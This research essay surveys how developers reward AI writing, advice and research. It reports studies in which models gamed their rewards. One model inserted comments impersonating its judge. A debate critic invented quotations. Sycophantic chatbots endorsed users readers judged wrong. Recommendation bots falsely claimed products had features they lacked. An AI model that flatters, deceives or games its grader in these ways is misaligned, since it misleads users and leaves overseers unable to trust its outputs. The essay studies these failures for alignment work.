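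Programs can also measure the grammar that makes sentences hard to follow. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied chat, coding and essay text from nine recent models. They counted features that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading, including three or more nouns in a row, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), grammatically linked words that are far apart, and clauses that omit "that". They also counted inanimate subjects paired with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." All nine models used more of these pairings and more rare word combinations than people do.

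Translating each sentence into Japanese and back tested whether plainer wording was available. The retranslated sentences usually had fewer of the difficult features, so the models' wording was mostly harder than it needed to be. Claude Opus 5.5 had lower values for these features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, which suggests that developers can reverse the trend.

Clark and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards correct and compact answers without regard to readers. They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, with a penalty for length. Each event had two correct wordings, one usually shorter, for instance because it left out an optional "that". When nothing held the model close to its original behaviour, even the smallest length penalty made it drop "that" more than 98% of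 the time. People tend to keep the word when what follows is hard to predict. The effect spread to other phrases with an optional "that", but to only one of four unrelated constructions. This is a clear small-scale case of exact checks damaging a quality they don't measure, though it doesn't prove the same thing happened to frontier models.

A developer could add these counts to the reward in the same way as sentence length. They aren't strictly exact checks, because a neural parser finds the grammar and another model classifies some of the verbs. The target should also be how often each feature appears in human writing instead of zero, because "the job you hate" is clear without "that", and a good novelist may give a house a verb normally used for living things. Clark and colleagues did not ask people to read the texts, so it is unknown how much easier prose becomes to read when the counts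 fall.

### Rewards learned from edits and votes

A developer can train a judge on experts' choices instead of writing criteria. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a small network to score prose from 1 to 10, using 1,000 AI-written paragraphs, each paired with a professional writer's edited version. The network agreed with their benchmark's judgments 74.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o.

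Much of this lead came from distinguishing human writing from AI writing. A commercial detector of AI text, which was not trained to judge quality, scored 65.0% on the same benchmark. The trained network scored 67.3% on pairs in which people had written both texts, about the same as o3. The network also had trouble recognising very good human prose until the team added 180 published paragraphs, including 100 by award-winning authors. The Meta rubrics need the same scrutiny because they were also learned from pairs in which the human text was always the better one.

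Nine professional writers then ranked AI drafts and edited versions of them. They agreed with the network on 66% of pairs, and on 72.2% when its scores differed by more than a point. That agreement makes the network useful for choosing the best of 20 edits, which is how the team used it. The team did not train a writing model on the network's scores, so nobody knows how accurate the scores would stay if a model were trained to raise them.

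*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of authorship by using pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum, with readers' votes as the measure of quality. The researchers removed pairs until longer stories no longer won more often, so a model judging the stories couldn't succeed by favoring length. The best models trained on the 43,827 pairs predicted the more popular story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best untrained model.

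Two of their results bear on whether such preferences can be put into words. A simple model that used only features people could interpret, such as introspection, emotional resonance and shifts in tone, predicted 61.2% of the choices. Guessing would get 50%, so the simple model achieved 40% of the full judge's advantage over guessing. When the researchers trained a judge to write out its reasons before choosing, accuracy fell to 72%. Both results are consistent with Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell, but they also have more ordinary explanations. The simple model was small, and the judge learned from reasons written by GPT-4.1, which may have been poor.

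The judges did much worse on new material. Fein and colleagues had GPT models write stories, then asked people to compare the ones that a trained judge ranked best and worst. People agreed with the judge only 56.4% of the time. A policy in training also produces model-written stories, so this figure is a better guide than the 78% to the judge's value as a reward.

### Better rubrics without expert examples

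In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) tried to get better rubrics from the writing request alone. A model lists 15 to 20 qualities that the request calls for, merges them into five to eight, and describes what each level of performance looks like. The writing model receives the rubric before it starts, and a judge uses the same rubric to set the reward.

A rubric-based procedure raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's WritingBench score from 0.681 to 0.863, but only to 0.766 when a model wrote the rubrics in a single step. Four human experts using the benchmark's criteria also scored the trained model higher, at 0.708 compared with 0.546. However, reinforcement learning contributed only 0.047 of the 0.182 gain. The rest came from imitating selected answers by a larger model and from following a rubric that a small helper model supplies for each new request. The experiment is therefore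 better evidence that good instructions help a writer than that a rubric makes a good reward. It is also weak evidence about expert-level prose, because nothing in the method checks whether the rubrics would rank an expert's text above a fluent model's.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) kept a short list of handwritten criteria but changed how training used them. The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training. It compares two stories on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other stories in its group that it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest.

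The researchers chose to train for 100 steps after an experiment in which they trained each model on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. The models kept improving on their own criterion, but the overall quality of their stories rose only until about step 100 and then declined. This is an example of Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide to quality once it is the target.

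The team tested the two changes separately on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The figures are win rates against the untrained model, with GPT-5.2 judging.

| | All criteria from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores each story alone | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Judge compares stories in pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Comparing stories with each other produced most of the gain. Adding criteria gradually helped only when combined with comparison, and then by only about four points. On medical questions, by contrast, adding criteria gradually produced most of the gain, even when answers were scored separately. Motwani and colleagues explain that a judge can reliably score a medical criterion on its own, such as whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but "a clear plot structure" means little without another story to compare. Three professional annotators preferred the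 trained model's stories in 70.5% of pairs.

The paper also gives a mathematical argument for narrow questions. Suppose a holistic judge gives criterion m a share αₘ of its attention, and the probability of preferring a story follows the same S-shaped curve that reward models use. When the two stories are close, one holistic verdict carries only αₘ² times as much information about criterion m as a verdict on m alone. With seven equally weighted criteria, that is 1/49, so even seven holistic verdicts provide only a seventh as much information about each criterion as one narrow verdict on it. Narrow judges therefore have a real advantage, provided that the criteria add up to what readers value. If a story's quality depends on something outside the list, a holistic verdict might contain information about it that the seven narrow verdicts lack.

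### How much of the standard is in the words

If a rubric fully captured a standard, any competent reader could apply it and get similar results. The Meta team came close to testing this by giving four judges the same fitted instructions. The figures are the experts' average lead over Muse Spark.

| Judge | Paper sections | Stories | Wikipedia sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | +1.65 | +4.52 | +2.64 |
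| Muse Spark 1.1 | +2.76 | +2.77 | +1.07 |
| Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion parameters) | +1.95 | +2.22 | +1.10 |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters) | +2.15 | −0.80 | −1.16 |

For papers, the weakest judge did about as well as the others. Whether a detail belongs in an abstract is nearly a narrow question, and a modest model can answer it once the question is in the instructions. For stories, the weakest judge ranked the model's text above the prize-winning authors', while GPT-5.6, given the same instructions, strongly favoured the authors'. Recognising whether a passage continues an author's voice takes an ability that the instructions don't supply. The team therefore seems to have written down much of what separates experts from models in academic prose, but much less of it in fiction.

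Writing the standard also takes skill. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 both found instructions that favoured the experts, while Muse Spark struggled to find any. Seeing an example helps too. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, the experts' lead on the test papers grew from 1.79 to 2.49 when the model writing the rubric for a paper could read the expert's hidden section. However, such a rubric favours the text it came from.

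Human readers also have difficulty agreeing on broad verdicts. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts what makes text read like low-quality AI output, turned the answers into a list of faults, and had three copy-editors mark news articles and short answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of editors on whether a text was slop overall ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. Agreement on particular faults was 0.75 for factual errors, 0.55 for thin content and 0.51 for incoherence, but only 0.24 for tone. Even the higher figures need caution, because agreement on every fault is below 0.2 on a measure that corrects for chance differently.

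The low figure for tone fits the pattern in the judges' results. Narrow questions about what a passage contains or leaves out work well, and questions about how it sounds work less well. A developer training a model to write reports could reasonably rely on a page of criteria fitted to good examples and recheck them after each round of training. For fiction, the choice of judge matters at least as much as the criteria. A weak judge can still help a weak writer, as the frozen 4-billion-parameter model did in Motwani and colleagues' work, because it only has to identify which of two ordinary stories has the clearer plot. But their trained model still lost 60% of its comparisons with an untrained model twice its size.

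## Advice and research: when the text does not show how good it is

Ana Reyes will find out how good her letter of advice was when her landlord pays or refuses, weeks after the model wrote it. A research team may wait years to learn whether it picked a good direction. A reward can't recover these facts from a text that doesn't contain them, however expressive its language is. Developers therefore score advice and research plans on stand-ins, such as agreement with an expert's answer, an expert's preference or the user's approval.

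### Rubrics built from reference answers

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions. For each question, another model used a reference answer to write a rubric, usually with seven or eight items, and labelled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction takes 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended starting dose is only about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric's two essential items are the formula and the dose of about 150. Three important items cover the arithmetic, the patient's data and the reason for a partial dose, and there is one optional item and one pitfall. One version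 of the reward gives each essential item a weight of 1, each important item 0.7, the optional item 0.3 and the pitfall 0.9, for a total of 5.3. An answer that gets everything right except the dose still scores 4.3/5.3, or 81%.

A program could check several of these items by searching for the numbers 780 and 150. But all the items measure agreement with the reference answer. If 150 is the wrong dose, the rubric still rewards it, because the score doesn't depend on whether patients recover.

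On HealthBench, the best rubric reward beat a plain score out of ten by up to 31% in relative terms. A second experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing, and it helps show where such gains come from.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Mark out of ten | 23.9 |
| Mark out of ten from a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
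| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points to the plain mark, and giving it a rubric written without the reference added 8.1. A rubric based on the reference added 12. So the information in the reference helped about as much as the list of criteria. Imitating expert answers did worst, although imitation produced most of the gain in Jiang and colleagues' experiments on general prompts.

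In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark. In the main experiment, this worked better overall than adding up separate verdicts with fixed weights, which Gunjal and colleagues call brittle. The most successful reward was therefore a holistic judge with a checklist, a result that supports about half of each position.

Some of the 31% gain may come from answers that happen to suit the judge, because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and in the main tests. GPT-4o-mini was also the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, where policies earned more and more undeserved credit from it.

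### How far doctors agree

HealthBench also includes physicians' verdicts on whether particular answers meet particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Most cases had two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians said yes 77% of the time, so two who answered at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. They therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but only modestly, even on yes-or-no questions.

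*HealthBench* reports that two physicians agree with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and that a model and a physician agree within the same range. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, found slightly lower agreement for models. On 52 of the original HealthBench conversations, model judges scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against the physicians, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other, on a measure that weights yes and no equally.

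Differences in how strict doctors are explain very little of this disagreement. A doctor's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and judging within their own specialty had no detectable effect, though that test was weak. The odds that doctors disagreed were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or contained an ambiguous phrase, but didn't change when the medicine itself was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling gaps in the conversations could reduce disagreement. It wouldn't remove much, because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation and nearly all the rest was specific to the case.

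A developer who checks a narrow judge against one doctor can't expect much better agreement than these figures. Physicians disagreed 30% of the time on criteria about whether an answer sought missing context, and 19% of the time on criteria about how it expressed uncertainty. The developer should be able to expect far higher agreement on a question like "Does the letter give the 31 May deadline?"

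### What law professors prefer

Expert preference can stand in for a measure of quality, and it needs no rubric. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 professors who teach contract law from the same casebook. The professors supplied questions that students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor answered some of these, then read pairs of anonymous answers and picked the one in each pair they would rather give a student.

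In 2,918 comparisons, professors preferred a model's answer to a colleague's 75.33% of the time. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, both from 2025. The professors flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers. Individual professors had between 1% and almost 40% of their answers flagged, so some did much better than the average.

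Gemini won 77% of comparisons on questions about cases and statutes. It won nearly as often, 74%, on hypotheticals, where a student has to apply the law to new facts, so better recall of the law doesn't explain the result. Longer answers tended to win, but length and other surface features accounted for only part of the models' lead.

Salinas and colleagues also argue that the professors share a professional standard, because they agreed more often than a shared preference for the models would explain. The evidence for this is uneven. If every professor had picked Gemini's answer 76% of the time regardless of its content, two of them would have agreed on about 63% of pairs. They agreed on 77% of pairs for policy questions, but only 65% to 68% for the other kinds. The higher agreement on policy is surprising, since those questions are the least likely to have a single right answer.

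A holistic judge could reproduce the professors' preferences fairly well. Llama-4 Maverick, a Meta model, predicted the majority's choice about as reliably as the professor who agreed most with the others. But Salinas and colleagues say they measured which answers experts prefer, not whether students learn more from them. The harm flags are also professors' predictions, made about students who never saw the answers.

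### Facts, deadlines and the person

Office-hours questions suit this kind of test because the right answer is nearly the same for every student, whereas good personal advice depends on the person's circumstances. The Reyes letter contains a deadline, a legal procedure and a sum of money, which anyone with the statute and her file can check. It also recommends a courteous first request, which is good advice only because she needs a reference from this landlord. A tenant with the same dates and deposit who had already signed a new lease might do better with a firmer letter.

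Exact checks and narrow judges can handle the first part well, but they can handle the second only if the prompt contains the relevant facts. If the prompt didn't mention the reference, no judge could tell from the letter whether courtesy mattered. A developer could still reward the model for asking, by giving the judge a question such as "Did the adviser find out whether she needs anything from the landlord before suggesting court?"

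Evaluators who have a person's details can directly rate how well advice fits that person. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated two structured agents as better aligned with each patient's health context than a chatbot with minimal instructions. Users of these agents were also more likely to say they felt prepared. However, they answered the survey straight after the conversation, so they could only report what they expected of the visit, not how it went.

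A chatbot that knows more about a person doesn't necessarily do better in such surveys. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared ordinary chatbots with ones that remembered earlier sessions or had the user's answers to a questionnaire. Neither kind of personalisation changed people's confidence in their own abilities or how much they liked the chatbot.

### When approval and benefit diverge

User ratings are the easiest signal for a developer to collect, but for personal advice they can favor the worse answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

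The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to endorse their behaviour or not to. People with the endorsing chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

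A reward based on these ratings would favour the flattering chatbot. It is less certain that flattery harmed the participants, because Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and didn't follow up on the quarrels. Some participants may have been right not to apologise. The first experiment avoids that problem by using cases where readers agreed who was at fault, and its effects were larger.

The verification position has some support here. The flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, and a narrow judge can check for both. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that a policy would soon learn to add a token sentence about the other side, so the criterion should require something specific, such as a plausible reason for what the other person did.

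Low approval is an equally unreliable sign of bad advice. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which some patients had access to a chatbot around their visit to a doctor. Those patients were less satisfied overall and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Not following a doctor's advice can spare a patient unnecessary treatment or deprive them of treatment they need, and a satisfaction score doesn't show which happened.

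### Waiting for the outcome

Another option is to delay the rating until people know what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with chatbots that recommend products, restaurants and courses. The customer has a requirement and chooses one of three options or none, but only the chatbot can see the full table of features. The true value of the advice is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $800 and a customer who needs 8K pays $1,000 for a different 8K set, the advice is worth 0.8.

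A short program can compute this value exactly if it has the product table and the purchase. Customers who rate the chatbot at the end of the conversation have neither, so they have to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction.

A larger model played the customers in training. When the reward came from ratings at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the true value fell below zero, because the chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the simulated customers learned something about what they had bought before giving their rating, satisfaction and true value rose together. In a study with human participants, people also made better purchases and were more satisfied with chatbots trained the second way. The chatbots had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old, but the incentive to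 make false claims doesn't depend on their size.

In most of these experiments the outcomes were simulated too. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even with an inaccurate simulator, because nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change the simulator's errors. That rules out one kind of manipulation, but the chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. For example, if the simulator overestimates how well tenants do in small claims court, the chatbot could learn to send them there.

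Real outcomes don't have this fault, but they are slow and noisy. Suppose 70% of the service's clients get their deposits back with the current letters, and 75% would with better ones. The service would need about 1,250 clients for each version of the letter to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to wait months for the results, while a training run compares thousands of letters in a day or two. Rewarding money recovered also encourages threats and forged evidence, as noted earlier.

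The service could instead use real outcomes to check the rubric. Once or twice a year, it could test whether letters that score well recover more deposits, and which rubric questions predict success. Outcomes arrive more slowly than rubric scores, but the service could use them to correct the rubric without training any policy on them directly.

### Proof checkers and the choice of problem

One research task, writing mathematical proofs, has a nearly perfect check. AI systems now write these proofs in formal languages, and a proof checker tests every step. Once someone has stated the theorem correctly, the verdict is exact however long the proof is.

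The checker does not measure whether a theorem was worth proving. It accepts a proof that 2 + 3 = 5 as readily as a proof of a famous conjecture, so a policy that earned a point for every verified theorem could fill its output with proofs of simple sums. In practice people choose the problems, and their choice is part of the reward even though it is not written in the code. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, argue that this kind of choice is becoming the bottleneck in science, because AI can now produce plausible ideas much faster than anyone can decide which deserve attention.

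### Whether safety researchers share a target

To train a judge for research directions, a developer needs experts whose preferences are consistent enough to learn. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measured this consistency for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. When two proposals addressed the same question, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

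The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, their preference matched those of the two researchers who weren't in it 68% of the time. Agreement across all levels of confidence was 49% after discussion, so discussion alone didn't produce the higher figure. Researchers were strongly confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, so the higher agreement applies to fewer than one in five.

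The final benchmark contains 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart. On these pairs, other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The models ranged from about 41% to 60%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, though only narrowly above chance, and the other models' results were indistinguishable from guessing.

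These figures are compatible with a stable target but don't prove that there is one. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so agreement rates of 53%, 68% and 77% correspond to q values of 62%, 80% and 87%. Low agreement can therefore occur even when there is a real difference in quality, if individual researchers often miss it. But the agreement could also come from shared mistaken preferences, since all ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre.

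The reasons for disagreement are more informative than the percentages. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a model to sort them:

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| A researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| A researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| They expected different experimental results | 23% |
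| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

The first four reasons make up 37%, and careful reading or a literature search could resolve most of them. A narrow judge with a search tool is well suited to checking whether someone has already done the work. The 23% about expected results depends on facts nobody has yet, so only running the experiment would settle it. The 21% about weights depends on priorities that a developer has to choose and write down, since even a more capable judge would be guessing at them.

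Some of the models' errors look fixable too. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had the same question. With so few pairs, that figure is only a rough guide.

### Learning from what journals published

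Individual experts may disagree while their field as a whole still sorts work fairly consistently. Gong and colleagues used this idea to train judges for eight social sciences. They divided each field's journals into four tiers and reduced published articles to short pitches, with the research question and theory but no methods, results or names. A model then had to predict the tier from the pitch. In management, the one field where they also recruited human experts, the results were as follows:

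| Who predicted the tier | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Eleven frontier models with written criteria, on average | 31.1% |
| Journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Model trained by reinforcement to reason before answering | 40.3% |
| Majority vote of the editors and board members, without ties | 41.6% |
| Four models trained directly on past pitches and their tiers | 55.0–59.2% |

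In psychology, the best trained model reached 85.5%. Examples worked well but written criteria worked badly, and writing out reasons seemed to hurt performance, as it had for Fein and colleagues' story judges. Gong and colleagues see this as support for Polanyi, since the models learned from the record a standard that no editor had put into words.

Another of their results weakens that conclusion. When the models only had to choose between two pitches, three frontier models without this training got 74.0% to 78.7% right, compared with 84.3% for a trained one. The frontier models could already rank pitches fairly well, and much of what they lacked was knowledge of where the field sets the boundaries between its tiers. A training reward mainly has to rank pitches correctly, so the relevant advantage is closer to 6 points than 28.

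Nobody has yet used these judges to train a model that proposes research, and there are reasons for caution. One small trained judge dropped from 57.5% to 33.3% when the pitches were cut to a short statement of the idea, which suggests that it relied heavily on the wording, and a policy could easily exploit that. The standard also changes over time. A judge trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 got 46.7% on recent ones and rated too many pitches as exceptional, while the same model trained on newer articles got 58.3%. A journal's tier also records what editors accepted, which may favour incremental work within the dominant school. Gong and colleagues recommend using the judges to sort submissions, with people deciding the uncertain cases.

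### Models reviewing models' proposals

A developer might instead have a frontier model score research plans against a rubric. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, tested this on eight projects in physics and astronomy. For each project, a researcher and three chatbots wrote one-page plans from the same title, background and goal. Four senior researchers and two newer models then scored all 32 plans without knowing who had written them.

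The human reviewers gave both the AI-written and the human-written plans about 3.5 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written plans 4.47 and the human-written ones 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47. The experts may have put little effort into some of the one-page plans, but that can't explain why human and AI reviewers scored the same plans differently.

Splitting the score into four criteria showed where the bias was strongest but didn't remove it. On clarity and structure, the model reviewers gave the AI-written plans almost full marks and the human ones 3.75 out of 5. The gap was smallest on whether the methods suited the goal, which takes the most knowledge of physics to judge. Both model reviewers gave all eight of DeepSeek's plans a 5 for clarity, and a criterion that scores every plan the same would contribute nothing in training.

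### Directing an agent that builds benchmarks

*Aligning Autoresearch* also tested how much a person's sense of direction adds when an AI agent does the research. The agent had to build a benchmark for other research agents. In each of ten rounds, it measured how well two models solved its tasks, and model judges assessed the tasks. The paper treats lower solver scores as better, as long as the judges find the tasks valid, because a benchmark that every model passes can't measure progress. Difficulty alone would be a poor reward, since the easiest way to lower the scores is to set impossible tasks. In one run, the judges rejected the hardest version of the benchmark so far because its tasks weren't feasible.

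Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the loop, then attempted the best version from each run.

| Direction from a person | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|
| None, with the agent choosing the subject | 98.0 |
| Judging replies to peer reviewers, one sentence of direction | 83.1 |
| Judging replies to peer reviewers, detailed direction | 65.9 |
| Avoiding ideas known to fail, one sentence of direction | 90.7 |
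| Avoiding ideas known to fail, detailed direction | 84.4 |

The drop from 98.0 to 65.9 overstates the effect of detailed direction, because the first figure comes from a single run on a different subject. Within a subject, replacing one sentence of direction with detailed direction lowered the score by 17.2 points in one case and 6.3 in the other. The detailed version also came with hand-picked sources, so part of the benefit may have come from better material.

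A third benchmark, about finding bugs that quietly spoil a training run, gives a cleaner comparison. After five rounds the agent had stalled, with one solver still scoring above 92. The researchers continued the same run twice, once without help and once with three instructions from a person: to give the solver a job lasting several hours, to use complete source files instead of excerpts, and to grade each repair by how the program behaved. The solver's score fell to 88.1 without the instructions and 64.2 with them. Any developer could now add these instructions to a rubric for benchmark design, but the agent hadn't come up with them in five rounds of feedback from solvers and judges.

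## Where each position would direct alignment effort

Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, is itself open-ended. Many researchers hope to hand more of it to AI systems, which will need to be rewarded for that work too. People who disagree about reward languages should therefore also disagree about where to spend money and researchers' time.

If open-ended work needs holistic judgement, a model can inherit any weakness in the judge that trains it. Effort should then go into expert verdicts for training judges, ways to help judges notice mistakes, training methods that keep judges accurate, and studies of what sways them. If exact checks and narrow judges capture most of the value, effort should go instead into better tests, formal specifications and training environments without loopholes. A third view holds that any imperfect reward teaches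 a model to please its grader, and that preventing this matters more than the choice of reward language.

### Giving the judge a critic

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger AI systems. Two systems argue about an answer, and the judge decides which is right. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw more easily once an opponent has pointed it out.

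In the Reyes example, a critic could quote the sentence in Draft A that accuses the landlord of theft, and point out that Reyes needs a reference from this landlord. The judge would only have to confirm that the sentence is in the letter and that the prompt mentions the reference. Both checks are narrow, although nobody wrote them beforehand. Debate could therefore let narrow judges handle some of the remainder, so it should interest people on both sides.

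Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind by training a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The model in training both wrote solutions and criticised them. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes accepted it, the writer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

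Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued. That would be valuable for open-ended work, where a developer has no answer key to use in deciding when to stop training.

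The critic did not become honest, though. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. It pointed out steps that the solution had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of the problem. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but leave less room to explain a subtle mistake.

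An exact check could help catch the invented quotations, since a program can search the solution for each one. Kenton and colleagues don't report trying this. When they showed the judge two solutions at once instead of one, the model exploited the judge faster. Comparison had helped in experiments by Jia and colleagues and by Motwani and colleagues, so a developer can't assume that a method that works for stories will also work where one answer is correct.

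*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for success, based on code and logic tasks without any training. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In two pairings where the critic was no better than the judge, debate didn't help, and the judge checked much less once a critic had joined. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. (With their weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues did find that a rebuttal helped.)

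A developer can test both conditions before training. The first currently looks hard to meet for research proposals, because even the best model fell well short of the experts on the benchmark by Baig and colleagues. Such a model might still find particular mistakes, but nobody has shown that it would judge a proposal's overall worth better than an expert.

### People, models and panels as judges

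Debate seems to help people more reliably than it helps weaker models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both a true and a false claim about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. In the basic experiment, reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

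This is a real improvement, but guessing would give 50%, so rewards from these judges would still be very noisy. Among the model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could be due to chance.

Weighted voting among groups of people also raised accuracy, from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining model judges improved their accuracy significantly. When groups of similar models discussed the question, a minority with the right answer often gave it up. This happened more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one, even when the correct models had been more confident.

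*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests why panels of models add so little. Taking the median verdict of three language models did not clearly beat the best single judge on any set of tasks. In 83 cases where a different kind of model had confidently given the wrong answer, the panel gave the same wrong answer in 82. Some of the reference labels may have been wrong, which would also produce this pattern. But if the mistakes are real, a policy that learns to exploit one judge will probably exploit the whole panel.

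The judgement position should therefore favour judges that make different mistakes over larger panels of similar judges. Stronger judges also help. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a tiny Qwen model on school mathematics against judges from the same family. Late in training, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99% of the wrong answers and one with 7 billion accepted 47%. Even the stronger judge was unreliable by then, so stronger judges still need testing during training.

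### Proofs and what they leave out

The most ambitious form of the verification position relies on proofs, which can cover every input of a given kind, whereas a test checks only one. Until recently, the main objection to it was that such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

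EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 programs developers use to feed random data into the libraries. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, so they might not hold on a real machine that differs from the model.

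Random testing could not cover that many inputs. But the property is so narrow that an image decoder could satisfy it by returning a blank picture for every file, much as a blank page earned 0.29 for avoiding a false promise. To rule this out, someone would have to specify what the right picture is.

Proofs could be useful in training even if no one can specify good writing. If a policy can crash the scoring program or change its memory, it may earn a reward without doing the task, and a proof can rule out whole classes of the faults that allow this. A proof could also show that a word counter follows its definition of a word for every letter a policy could write, but someone would still have to notice that the definition should count "$1,200" as a word.

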